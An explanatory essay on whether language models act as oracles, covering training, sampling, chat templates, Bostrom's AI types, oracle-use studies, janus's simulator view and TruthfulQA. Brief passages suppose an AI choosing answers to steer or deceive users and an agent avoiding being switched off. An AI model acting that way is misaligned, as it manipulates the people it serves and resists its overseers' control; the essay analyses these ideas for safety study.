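# Whether language models are oracles, and how prompts shape their answers

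## How a language model produces text

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and computes how probable each possible next word, or piece of a word, is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and people ask them questions about all kinds of subjects. But the models' knowledge comes mostly from training on a different task, continuing text that somebody else wrote, so it is not obvious whether they are systems for answering questions or systems for something else that often produces answers as a by-product. Writers on AI safety use the word "oracle" for an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. Whether a language model fits that description depends on what it computes and on what its developers and users build around it.

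### Tokens and probabilities

Text reaches the model as a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of one. Most developers build the list of tokens with byte-pair encoding, a method that began in file compression. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a three-letter alphabet. The method replaces the most frequent neighbouring pair in "abcababc", which is "ab", with a new symbol, d, and the string becomes "dcddc". It then replaces "dc", now the most frequent pair, with e, which leaves "ede". On a huge collection of real text, the same procedure gives common words their own tokens and splits rare words into several.

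The finished vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers outside computer science. Barolo attributes chatbots' once notorious failure to count the r's in "strawberry" to the splitting of text into tokens, because the input contained a few chunks of several letters each rather than individual letters.

Given a sequence of tokens, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. These probabilities add up to one. A single run of the model produces only these probabilities, not a sentence or an answer. The input can be long, up to a limit called the context window, which was 4,096 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 400,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5, counting both input and output.

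Next-token probabilities are enough to fix the probability of any text at all, by the chain rule of probability. For a text of T tokens,

P(text) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × … × P(token T | tokens 1 to T − 1)

where the upright bar means "given". A model of the next token is thus also, implicitly, a model of whole documents: news articles, quarrels on web forums, exam papers with the answers at the back.

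### Training on text

Before training, the model's probabilities are arbitrary. They depend on its parameters, which in a large model are billions of adjustable numbers, and training consists in adjusting these. The developer runs the model over a vast body of text, much of it from the web; for Llama 3 it came to about 15 trillion tokens. At every position the model computes its probabilities for the next token, and the training program compares them with the token that really follows. The penalty is the log loss:

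loss = −log P(the token that came next)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 when the model assigns the right token a probability of 0.5, 4.6 when the probability is 0.01, and close to 0 when the probability is close to 1. The program adds up the losses and repeatedly shifts the parameters a little in the direction that lowers the total.

Baptista and colleagues show that minimising the expected log loss is the same as minimising the Kullback-Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the mismatch between two probability distributions) between the texts in the data and the texts the model would generate. If the model is flexible enough, the loss is lowest when its next-token probabilities equal those of the data. For example, if three in ten documents with a certain opening continue with the word "however", the model with the lowest loss gives "however" a probability of 0.3 after that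 opening.

While a language model trains on a document, its input at each position is the real text up to that point, regardless of the probabilities it computed for earlier tokens. The model does not write any text during this process.

### Writing one token at a time

A separate program generates text by running the model in a loop. The program feeds in the prompt, chooses one token according to the probabilities the model returns, appends it, and feeds the longer text back in. The loop stops when the chosen token is a special end marker or the text reaches a length limit. In probability terms, the prompt is a condition, so the loop samples from the model's distribution over whole texts, restricted to those that begin with the prompt.

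In *What Broke & Why*, a handbook on the later stages of training, Verma (2026) points out that a model that has had only the training just described may well follow "What is the capital of France?" with more questions, because in its data one quiz question usually follows another. The numbers below illustrate Verma's point, but they are invented and, for simplicity, give only four tokens any chance of coming next.

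| Next token | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| The | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Paris | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| It | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The first column of numbers gives the model's own probabilities. The program uses these probabilities to draw a token at random. Suppose it draws "The". The text is now "What is the capital of France? The", and the next run of the model gives 0.80 to "capital", 0.15 to "answer" and 0.05 to "city". The program draws "capital". The model then gives 0.75 to "of", 0.20 to "is" and 0.05 to "city", and the program happens to draw "is". Next, the model gives 0.90 to "Paris", and the program draws it. A full stop and the end marker finish the text.

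By the chain rule, the chance of getting "The capital is Paris" was 0.25 × 0.80 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 0.036. Other wordings also lead to Paris, so the chance of a correct answer is much higher. But with the same model and the same prompt, the first draw is "What" half the time, and the likely result is then a question about the capital of Germany.

Some programs always take the most probable token, a rule known as greedy decoding. In this example, greedy decoding begins with "What" every time and never arrives at an answer, although half of the probability lies on openings that could lead to one. The rule also does not reliably find the most probable text as a whole, since an unlikely first token may be followed by a very likely continuation. Comparing all possible continuations would find it, but their number grows exponentially with length.

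Temperature, usually written τ, adjusts how much randomness there is. The model first computes a raw score z for each token and then converts the scores into probabilities:

P(token v) = exp(z_v / τ) / (sum of exp(z_u / τ) over all tokens u)

At τ = 1 the probabilities stay as they are. A smaller τ widens the differences between the scores, which shifts probability from unlikely tokens to likely ones, and a larger τ makes the probabilities more even. The other two columns of the table show these effects. As τ approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

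Users of current models often cannot change this setting. Barolo notes that GPT-5 replaced it with a control for how much reasoning the model writes out, and OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, warns that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 silently ignores it. Someone who asks a question once sees a single draw from a distribution of possible replies, and for many models the wording of the prompt is the main remaining way to change that distribution.

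### Base model, assistant and product

In ordinary talk "the model" can mean several different things, and much confusion over whether language models answer questions comes from running them together.

A base model is a network that has gone through only pre-training, the next-token training described above. Verma writes, "A base model does not answer you. It continues you." Barolo gave the same input to two versions of a small model from the French company Mistral. The base version continued the instruction, while the version with further training replied to it.

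That further training is post-training, and it comes in three main kinds:

- Supervised fine-tuning keeps the log loss but changes the text. The new data consist of requests paired with good responses, so that a response becomes the likely thing to follow a request. OpenAI's early InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 such examples by human writers. Current developers often use millions, many of them machine-made.
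- Preference training starts from people's judgments about which of several responses is better. In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network learns to predict those judgments and turns them into a numerical reward. Training then raises the model's expected reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the model it started as. In symbols, it maximises E[reward] − β × KL(new model ‖ old model), where KL is the divergence from before and β sets the strength of the penalty.
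- Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judgment with a program that checks the outcome, for example whether a sum comes out right or a piece of code passes its tests.

In reinforcement learning, unlike in pre-training, the model generates whole texts during training, and its parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring texts more likely. The model still assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a loop still samples from these probabilities. But they now favour the kind of text that earned reward and no longer estimate how a web document would continue, which matters for classifying the model. On one view, the model now produces the replies of a particular character, the Assistant persona.

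Developers combine the stages differently. Verma writes that the usual order is supervised fine-tuning, then training on preferences, then training on verifiable rewards, and that leading laboratories repeat the sequence. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of six open models, describes three that went through supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning.

The product that people open in a browser combines a post-trained model with software that formats the conversation, adds text the user does not see, and may run tools for the model.

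### A chat as a single document

In a chat, the model's input is one continuous text, although the screen shows separate messages. The software joins the messages so far into a single token sequence, with special tokens marking where each speaker's turn starts or ends, and finishes the sequence where the assistant's turn begins. The model continues from there until it produces the token that marks the end of the turn. The software then stops running the model and waits for the user. When the next message arrives, the software adds it to the end of the text and runs the model on the whole text again. The first reply is now part of that text, so it influences the second.

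Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, the documentation of a widely used software library, states that models with chat training, like those without it, continue a sequence of tokens. It gives two examples. If a programmer leaves out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, the model may extend the user's message instead of replying to it. If the programmer writes the first few characters of the assistant's reply, the model continues from them, which is useful for forcing an answer into a particular format.

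The markers are a convention. Two chat models built from the same Mistral base model use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that performance drops drastically with the wrong set. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* explains that a fixed set works because the Gemma chat models are trained on examples containing the same markers that are used when the models are run.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers made rudimentary assistants before any post-training. They gave a base model a dialogue between a human and an assistant and let it complete the assistant's lines. One version, from 2021, placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model was still predicting text, but the samples made helpful replies the probable continuation.

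In a commercial product, the document usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions and information from the company or programmer who set up the product. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, every conversation in the Claude apps starts with one. For each current model, Anthropic publishes the version used in some chats with web search off, but not the other versions. Programmers who use Claude through Anthropic's programming interface do not get these prompts and can supply their own.

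Willison (2026), in *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the published part of the system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains rules on copyright and drugs, a request for brevity, a ban on the word "genuinely", the date at which the model's reliable knowledge ends (June 2026) and a slot for the current date. When Willison asked about a feature that this text does not mention, the model referred to additional blocks for tools, memory and web search. A model's account of its own input is weak evidence taken alone, but this one agrees with Anthropic's statement that other versions exist. The question a user types is only part of the text that the answer continues, and often a small part.

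As of December 2026, developers heavily post-train all the leading models, and many of these models write out long reasoning before they reply. They also often work as agents, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as systems that pursue goals using tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface. The underlying loop is the same. In Barolo's example, a model asked about today's weather in Vienna writes a line of structured text that names a weather function and the city. The surrounding software recognises the line, calls the weather service and pastes the result into the document, and the model continues from there. An agent's session is therefore also a growing text, but some of its tokens trigger actions in the outside world.

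## What makes a system an oracle

Writers on AI safety distinguish oracles from systems that do more than answer questions. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) define an Oracle AI as an AI that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". An agent whose tokens cause other software to send an email or buy a ticket falls outside this definition. They were concerned with hypothetical systems far more intelligent than people, which could do great harm in pursuit of flawed goals, and asked whether restricting such a system to answering questions would help. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would remain potentially dangerous. The definition doesn't specify a level of intelligence, so it applies to a pocket calculator or a language model as readily as to a superintelligence.

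### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the oracle with three other types of AI. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on the book, summarises the definitions. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, possibly in pursuit of long-range objectives. A reader commenting on the following week's notes, *Superintelligence 16*, quotes Bostrom's definition of a tool: "A system not designed to exhibit goal-directed behaviour."

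Suppose that a furniture maker in Porto wants to get a crate of chairs to a customer in Oslo cheaply.

| Type | What the furniture maker provides | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question: what is the cheapest way to send this crate to Oslo? | Names a carrier and a price, and does nothing else |
| Genie | A command: send this crate to Oslo as cheaply as possible | Books and pays the carrier, files the customs form, reports back and waits |
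| Sovereign | Standing charge of the firm's deliveries | Decides which crates to send and when, changes carriers, and carries on without further requests |
| Tool | A destination and a weight, typed into a form | Scores the available routes by a fixed formula and displays the list |

The tool's output looks much like the oracle's, because the word "tool" describes how a system works inside, while the other three names describe what it does in the world. Bostrom allows that an oracle could be either a tool or an agent that can act only by giving answers.

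The other boundaries are also blurry. If the furniture maker has an assistant who carries out whatever the oracle recommends, the oracle and the assistant together act as a genie. A genie given the command "tell me the cheapest route" acts as an oracle for that command. Bostrom holds that each type could more or less emulate the others, so they differ more in how people might keep control of them than in what they could ultimately achieve. Grace suggests that the division reflects two separate scales: how far a system acts on its own preferences, and how far people have a continuing say in what it does. An oracle ranks near the top of the second scale, since a person must read the answer and make a booking before anything happens in Oslo.

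### Four tests

The 2012 definition leaves a good deal open. A machine that replied to every question with a random sentence would act only through its replies, and nobody would want to call it an oracle. Other passages in the literature supply what is missing, though no single author puts the requirements together in the following list:

1. The system acts only by answering.
2. It aims at true answers.
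3. Its answers inform the asker.
4. It does not choose answers for their effects.

By definition, an oracle acts only by answering. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, write that an Oracle AI has no influence on the world except via its user. The test therefore applies to a whole installation, not to a model alone. A model that passes when its output goes to a screen can fail when its output goes to a payment system.

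A system can aim at truth without always achieving it. A weather service that is wrong one day in five still selects its forecasts for accuracy. A horoscope is selected for something else, even if it happens to come true. Applying this test requires knowing what the designers built the system to do, or what its training rewarded. A list of the system's right and wrong answers is evidence about this but doesn't settle it.

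Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, hold that a helpful result must be useful as well as correct. In their example, a user asks what the next meeting is, and the system replies that it is the one after the current meeting. The reply is correct but useless. To recognize this, a system needs some understanding of why people consult calendars, which logic does not supply. Villa and colleagues also hold that no algorithm can define either correctness or usefulness for complex systems with many purposes.

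One way to narrow the problem is to ask yes-or-no questions and have the oracle return a probability. The system then chooses a number instead of wording, and that number can be scored with log loss, the penalty used to train language models. As with next tokens, the average penalty is lowest when the stated probability equals the true chance. Log loss also favours informative answers. Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days. A forecaster who says 0.3 every morning is perfectly calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often rain follows, but tells the townspeople nothing new. Another forecaster, who says 0.9 on a quarter of the mornings and 0.1 on the rest, is also calibrated but separates likely wet days from likely dry ones. With natural logarithms, the average penalty is 0.61 for the first forecaster and 0.33 for the second.

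However, many questions do not fit the yes-or-no format. "Will the strike end this month?" can be answered only after someone decides what counts as an end, and "Why did the bridge collapse?" has no yes-or-no answer. For questions like these, the system must again choose among many possible wordings.

The remaining test is needed because a question usually has several true and informative answers, and something has to determine which one the system gives. If a patient asks about an operation, "nine in ten patients recover fully" and "one in ten patients does not recover fully" report the same statistic, but they may well leave the patient in different moods. If the system gives the cheerful version because cheerful patients consent more often, it is steering the patient, even though its answer is true.

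*Superintelligence 16* separates the two kinds of selection with two imaginary search programs. One searches for a plan that would produce many paperclips if the user carried it out. The other searches for a string of words that would lead to many paperclips if the user read it. The first program's scores do not depend on the user's reaction, so it may well return a plan that sounds terrible, which the user will then reject. The second scores persuasive strings highly, including deceptive ones. Grace describes the safer design as a machine that selects outputs for their accuracy as descriptions, not for their effect on the world.

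The test cannot forbid all effects, since informing someone already affects them. A system passes if it picks answers by fixed standards of accuracy and clarity rather than by forecasting what the asker will do next. One commenter on Grace's notes doubted that this distinction would hold for hard questions. When a question has no simple answer, the commenter argued, the choice of what to tell people may have such large consequences that the oracle is "moonlighting as a sovereign". The commenter seems right about the size of the consequences, but a system could have large effects without choosing its answers to produce them. Self-fulfilling predictions are a harder case, because their accuracy depends on their effects.

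Writers on AI safety also disagree over whether a very capable system could answer well without having goals of its own. The four tests don't settle this, because an agent could pass them if its only goal were to give accurate and clear answers. An observer would find it hard to confirm that goal from the answers alone.

### Two early candidates

In 2017, before chatbots built on language models were widely used, Sarma and Hay asked whether any existing system qualified as an oracle. The obvious candidates were question-answering programs. They discussed Watson, the IBM system that beat champion players on the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Wolfram Alpha, a website that computes answers from a large curated database.

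Wolfram Alpha does well on all four tests. It returns a page of results and takes no further action. Its builders chose and checked the data so that the results would be correct. The results are specific enough to use within the subjects it covers, although a question outside them may return something irrelevant or nothing. It calculates the results without modeling what the reader will do with them.

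Whether Watson counts as an oracle depends on the setting. A *Jeopardy!* contestant also decides when to buzz in, which clue to pick and how much money to stake, to try to win the game. But the same program could run without making these decisions. Holden Karnofsky, whose 2012 essay on tools Grace quotes in *Superintelligence 16*, pointed out that Watson can simply display its top candidate answers with a score for each. Watson then acts only by answering, and its scores rank the candidates by how likely they are to be right. This list arguably informs the user better than a single spoken reply, since it also shows when the program is unsure.

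Sarma and Hay nevertheless judged both systems poor candidates, for a reason largely unrelated to these tests. They wanted a model system for long-term safety research, and question-answering programs were built in such different ways, and seemed so likely to change, that a rigorous analysis of one might be little help in understanding the next. They preferred computer algebra systems such as Mathematica, which solve equations and compute integrals symbolically, and called them primitive examples of domain-specific oracles. Bostrom makes a similar point with calculators, which are superintelligent within a very narrow field.

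These cases show that narrow programs can pass the four tests for an oracle, and that this is neither rare nor hard to explain. In arithmetic, people can state exactly what makes an answer true, and a short result usually tells the asker what they wanted to know. Even so, Sarma and Hay found enough known flaws in computer algebra systems to recommend connecting them with theorem provers, which are programs that check each step of a proof from stated axioms. A system that takes any question in ordinary language has no such checker for most of the questions it receives.

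### Oracles in computer science

Computer scientists also use the word "oracle" in a more exact sense. One reader of *Oracle*, a wiki entry on the AI safety term, complained that the word already had a specific definition in the theory of computation that did not involve answering questions in natural language.

That definition goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1939. An oracle machine is an ordinary abstract computer with access to a black box, the oracle, that solves every instance of some fixed problem. In one common version, the computer writes an instance of the problem on a special tape and enters an "ask" state. In a single step, the solution replaces the question on the tape, and the computer continues. The theory does not specify how the oracle finds the solution. The biographical article *Alan Turing* quotes his only remark on this, that "it cannot be a machine".

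An oracle in computability theory may solve problems that no computer program can. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will ever stop on a given input. No program solves it in all cases. An oracle for the halting problem would make many other questions easy. For example, to learn whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, a mathematician could write a program that tries the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception, then ask the oracle whether that program halts. Mathematicians use machines with oracles to compare the difficulty of problems. If a machine with an oracle for problem B can solve problem A, then A is computable relative to B, whether or not anyone could build a device that solves B. Even a machine with a halting oracle cannot decide, in general, whether machines with the same oracle will halt.

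An oracle in Turing's sense is right by definition, so nobody has to ask whether it aims at truth. Its replies cannot be uninformative or manipulative, because the form of the problem fixes the form of the answer. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) keeps the structure of the oracle machine but replaces the black box with language models and other AI models. These models, as Wang acknowledges, are not guaranteed to be correct. The surrounding program therefore has to do work that Turing's machine did not need. Before each query, an algorithm breaks the task into parts and prepares the question. After each answer, another algorithm compares the reply with reference material from the user, keeps the parts that pass this check, and decides what to ask next.

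One of Wang's examples is estimating which school grade an article suits. GPT-4o often gave the wrong grade when asked directly. The machine instead uses one specially trained model to identify the article's genre and another to propose a grade. A third model then compares the article with others of known difficulty, and the program raises or lowers the estimate accordingly. On 1,654 articles, the machine was over 65% accurate, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. But Wang's definition allows the reference material to be empty, in which case the machine cannot check its answers by comparison.

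Villa and colleagues use the word even more broadly. They define an "AIOracle" as any system that first learns a model from a body of data and then uses the model to compute a result from a prompt and a context. The definition covers chatbots, classifiers, and also agents, whose result is code for some environment to execute. An agent that deletes files is therefore an AIOracle, although it fails the test of acting only by answering. The broad definition lets Villa and colleagues state security properties once for many kinds of system, but it doesn't require the results to be true.

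### Oracles as authorities

Outside these fields, an oracle is an authority that people consult and defer to, as the ancient Greeks consulted the priestess at Delphi. Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, study language models in this sense. By their definition, someone uses a model as an oracle when asking it for a judgment or decision on a subjective personal question, such as whether to leave a job. They classify the user's request regardless of how the model replies.

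Their typology pairs an oracle role with an alternative for each of four tasks. In the alternative roles, the model supplies material and the user judges.

| Task | Oracle role | Alternative role |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: states whether a friend's message means that she is upset | Contextualizer: lists several ways to read the message |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator: rules on whether a manager's criticism was unfair | Deliberator: sets out what bears on its fairness |
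| Choosing an action | Decision-maker: picks the user's fitness goals | Strategist: describes ways of finding suitable goals |
| Expressing oneself to others | Ghost-writer: composes a personal message | Editor: improves the user's own draft |

Cheng and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sort messages into these eight roles or a ninth category for everything else, such as factual questions, fiction and code. On 219 test messages, its labels matched those of two human annotators 72% and 74% of the time, compared with 11% expected from random labelling.

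The researchers first applied the method to about 68,000 prompts from two public collections. WildChat holds conversations with ChatGPT from April 2023 to May 2024, which they filtered for personal or subjective content, and ThoughtTrace holds conversations from 2026. Only 18% of the WildChat prompts, even after filtering, and 38% of the ThoughtTrace prompts were subjective personal questions. Among those, tasks about beliefs (understanding people and judging right and wrong) took the oracle form more than 90% of the time, compared with about 45% for requests for help choosing an action. The figure for beliefs doesn't show that people accept the answers uncritically, because "Does this message mean she is upset?" is the ordinary way to ask, and a person who asks it may still weigh the reply sceptically.

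Fifty-two American users of ChatGPT or Claude ran their own chat histories through the researchers' tool, a total of 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. Within the same person, the odds that a subjective personal message took the oracle form rose by about 40% a year. Oracle requests as a share of all messages showed no significant change, partly because people asked for less ghost-writing. When the writing roles were excluded, the share rose. WildChat, which covers a shorter and earlier period, also showed no significant change in the overall share. The evidence for a growing habit therefore comes from a small group of people who regularly used chatbots for personal matters, had long histories and agreed to share the results.

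Only 12 of the same 52 people correctly named the role they used most. When an oracle role was among their three most frequent, they ranked it near the bottom or left it out 49% of the time, compared with 19% for the alternative roles. After seeing the analysis, 19 people said they planned to ask for fewer verdicts, but Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they did.

The researchers ran a preregistered experiment with 520 participants to test whether people's ideas about AI affect how often they make oracle requests. Each participant discussed a personal choice they hadn't yet made with a partner. The researchers told half of them that the partner was an AI and the other half that it was another participant. Every partner was actually a language model, instructed in the "human" condition to play a person. Participants who thought they were talking to an AI made oracle requests in 20.0%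 of their messages, compared with 11.1% in the other group. But the model also behaved differently when it played a person, so the label may not explain the whole difference. The model's behavior had less opportunity to influence participants' second messages, which came after only one reply. In those messages, the rates were 16.9% in the AI group and 7.9% in the other. This makes an effect of the label more plausible, but that one reply could still have influenced the participants.

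A chatbot's manner may also affect how often people treat it as an oracle. Cheng and colleagues reanalysed a three-week trial in which 1,015 people talked with a sycophantic, contrary or balanced chatbot. Oracle requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic chatbot and 5.5% to the contrary one, compared with 4.4% to the balanced one. Because the sycophantic and contrary chatbots had similar rates, it is hard to attribute the difference to flattery in particular.

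Cheng and colleagues also tried to make the replies less oracular. When they added a note to the prompt saying that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, models gave an interpretation, decision or script less often. In a separate comparison, people slightly preferred the oracular replies, choosing those from models retrained to be less oracular 46% of the time. When asked which reply would better help them develop their own interpretation, they chose the retrained models' replies 53% of the time, which is not distinguishable from an even split.

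This is less relevant to the AI safety sense of "oracle" than the shared word suggests. People can defer to a coin, a horoscope or a random sentence generator, so their deference is no evidence that a system aims at truth or avoids steering them. Even the oracle at Delphi would struggle to meet the requirement to inform, because its replies were famously ambiguous. The two senses also favour different questions. Truth is easiest to test on factual questions, which Cheng and colleagues exclude from their typology. Whether someone is being unreasonable towards a sister has no agreed answer to check against. Asking for several interpretations instead of one verdict also doesn't make a system less of an oracle in the AI safety sense, since it still only answers questions.

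An oracle influences the world through its users, so how much protection comes from restricting it to answering depends partly on what they do with the answers. A user who checks each reply is a stronger barrier than one who does whatever the oracle recommends. The study did not measure how often people acted on the replies, so it cannot show how strong that barrier is in practice. The barrier can be weak when the model acts as a ghost-writer, because a user may forward its message to a friend without changing a word.

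## Why a pretrained model is not trained to answer questions

Wolfram Alpha's builders designed it to give correct answers, whereas developers train a base model to predict text, and its answers to questions are a by-product. The pseudonymous writer janus, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, emphasized this difference in the 2022 essay *Simulators*. janus argued that a model like OpenAI's GPT-3 is not an oracle and does not fit Bostrom's other types either.

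### How a text predictor came to look like an oracle

janus traced the impression partly to the way people use the models. GPT-3 ran behind an interface that computed a reply only when someone sent it text, returned only text, and usually kept nothing from one request to the next. From the outside, that is Bostrom's oracle.

The way researchers tested models strengthened the impression. Before large language models, they typically trained a system on pairs of questions and correct answers, which is called supervised learning, and compared systems on benchmarks made of similar pairs. GPT-2 and GPT-3 surprised people by doing well on many of these benchmarks without training on the pairs, and researchers kept using the benchmarks. Someone who sees only the scores will naturally picture a machine that is trying to get the answers right.

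According to janus, the view of language models as oracles assumes that training optimises the model to answer correctly and that its task is closed, meaning the task ends once the model has answered the question. The argument against these assumptions has four steps.

1. Log loss depends on which token came next in a document, not on whether the document is true. A model that could produce only true statements would be bad at predicting novels and celebrities' posts on Twitter.
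2. Log loss doesn't require an answer either. In real documents a question may precede an answer, another question, a joke or the rest of a story, and the model lowers its loss by giving each of these its due probability.
3. The one question a base model always answers is "which token comes next?" If each word is a token, the sentence "The answer is a question" supplies four such questions. After "The" the right answer is "answer", after "The answer" it is "is", and so on.
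4. Each answer, once added to the text, creates a new question of the same kind, so the process can go on without end. A program that labels a photograph "cat" has to stop there, because the label is not a photograph and cannot serve as its next input.

A pretrained model may do better on a problem if it first continues a text in which somebody works the problem out, but people who think of the model as an oracle will ask it for the answer straight away. For janus, a low benchmark score shows only how the model did with one kind of prompt, and a different prompt might get better results. People who think of the model as an oracle will tend to read the same score as a limit on what it can do.

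### What log loss rewards

Suppose that a question about health comes up in many documents. In 60% of them a popular myth follows, in 40% the truth, and nothing else in the text hints at which it will be. If the model gives the myth a probability of q and the truth 1 − q, its average loss is

L(q) = −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)

| Probability of the myth | Probability of the truth | Average loss (nats) |
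|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.673 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.848 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.767 |

Suppose 60% of the documents that address a question repeat a myth and the other 40% state the truth. If a model assigns the myth probability q, its average log loss is lowest where 0.6/q equals 0.4/(1 − q), which is at q = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model towards repeating the myth as often as the documents do. A model that puts 99% on the truth has about four times the loss of one that matches the documents, and putting all the probability on the myth also gives a high loss. But greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, gives the user the myth every time, even though the model assigns it a probability of only 60%.

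Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, ran a controlled version of this example. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to that solution and to every wrong solution the error-generating program could have written. A model that only reproduces the frequencies in its data scores 50%.

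When all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one consistent false rule, the correct solutions got between 43.5% and 48.8%, depending on the model's size. Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to length, since the false solutions were slightly shorter and short strings tend to be more probable. When the errors were random, the largest model in this series, with 86 million parameters, gave the correct solutions 59.0%. Models with up to 3 billion parameters showed the same contrast. In these conditions, then, training favoured truth a little over random errors but not over a consistent falsehood. A false rule of a different design was an exception, getting less than half, and Krestnikov could not establish why. A popular myth seems closer to the consistent rule than to random error, because the people who believe it mostly tell it the same way.

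A base model can produce falsehoods even when its training text contains none. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyse a model trained on error-free text. The model could avoid mistakes by always writing "I don't know", but pre-training aims to make it match the training text, and that answer would match very badly. To match the text well, the model has to write the kinds of statements people write, including statements about birthdays, and it can't work out a stranger's birthday from any pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the data appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Their proof covers any model fitted to a distribution of texts, so the errors come from the aim of resembling the data, and a model that wrote whole paragraphs at once would make them too.

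### Simulators and simulacra

If a base model is not an oracle, it might still be one of the other familiar types, and janus considered each of them.

An agent chooses actions for their results. During pre-training the model writes no text, so training can't adjust its parameters based on the results of what it writes. The documents come from people with conflicting aims, and many tokens, such as the year in a date stamp, don't serve any particular person's aim. Some users of GPT-3 described it as an agent that wants only to predict well or to play roles. janus replied that such an agent should try to make its future inputs easier to predict, to improve itself and to avoid being switched off. Pre-training doesn't encourage any of this, and janus had seen no sign of it.

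"Tool" suggests a program made for one job, such as a route planner, but nobody designed GPT-3 for most of the jobs it can do. "Genie" suits InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained further to follow instructions, but obedience is only one of many patterns in human writing.

A pretrained model most closely resembles a mimic. Engineers use the term "behaviour cloning" for training a system to reproduce a skilled person's recorded actions. janus objected that this suggests the system copies one person and cannot exceed that person's skill. But a language model learns from a vast number of writers and can continue prompts about situations that no document describes. As a counterexample to the limit on skill, janus cited the Decision Transformer, a sequence predictor that learned from random series of actions and could then generate highly successful ones.

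janus's own term is "simulator", with "simulacrum" (plural "simulacra") for anything that the simulator plays out. The comparison is with physics. When a student fails an exam, the laws of physics governed every movement of the pen, but nobody concludes that the laws of physics are weak at chemistry. In the same way, if a base model continues a story in which a drunken sailor names Sydney as the capital of Australia, the mistake is the sailor's. Given a story about a geography teacher, the same model may well produce "Canberra". Questions such as "Does GPT know this?" or "Is GPT an agent?" are ambiguous until the speaker specifies the simulator or a simulacrum. Simulacra can be agents, and several with opposed goals can appear in one scene. They can also be things without goals, such as the weather in a novel.

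This led janus to the prediction orthogonality thesis, an adaptation of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any goal. In janus's version, a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill in pursuing them, up to the limit of the model's own ability. For example, a perfect predictor of chess games would have to predict beginners' blunders as well as grandmasters' moves. This is awkward for anyone hoping for an oracle, because a better predictor can simulate a more convincing quack as well as a better expert, and the training objective does not favour either.

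### TruthfulQA

If log loss rewards popular myths in proportion to their popularity, larger models, which predict text better, should repeat them more faithfully. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) built the *TruthfulQA* benchmark to test this. They wrote 817 short questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracies, and one asks whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tried their first questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them first.

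An answer counted as true if it asserted nothing false, so "No comment" was acceptable. Lin and colleagues therefore also graded whether each answer was informative. These are the results for four sizes of GPT-3 with the same standard prompt, in per cent:

| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0 | 72.7 | 14.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9 | 86.3 | 19.3 |
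| 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 95.5 | 19.3 |
| 175 billion | 20.4 | 97.6 | 18.2 |

With a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, the largest model scored 58%, the best result of any model in the main comparison. A person with internet access scored 94% on a sample of 250 questions.

The fall from 37% to 20% became well known as a case of "inverse scaling", in which larger models do worse. The last column makes the fall look less dramatic, because the share of answers that were both true and informative did not fall overall. The smallest model's answers often counted as true because they were vague. For example, its answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that you smash a mirror, while the largest model's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck. Vagueness explains only part of the fall, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which compared the probabilities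 of fixed answers.

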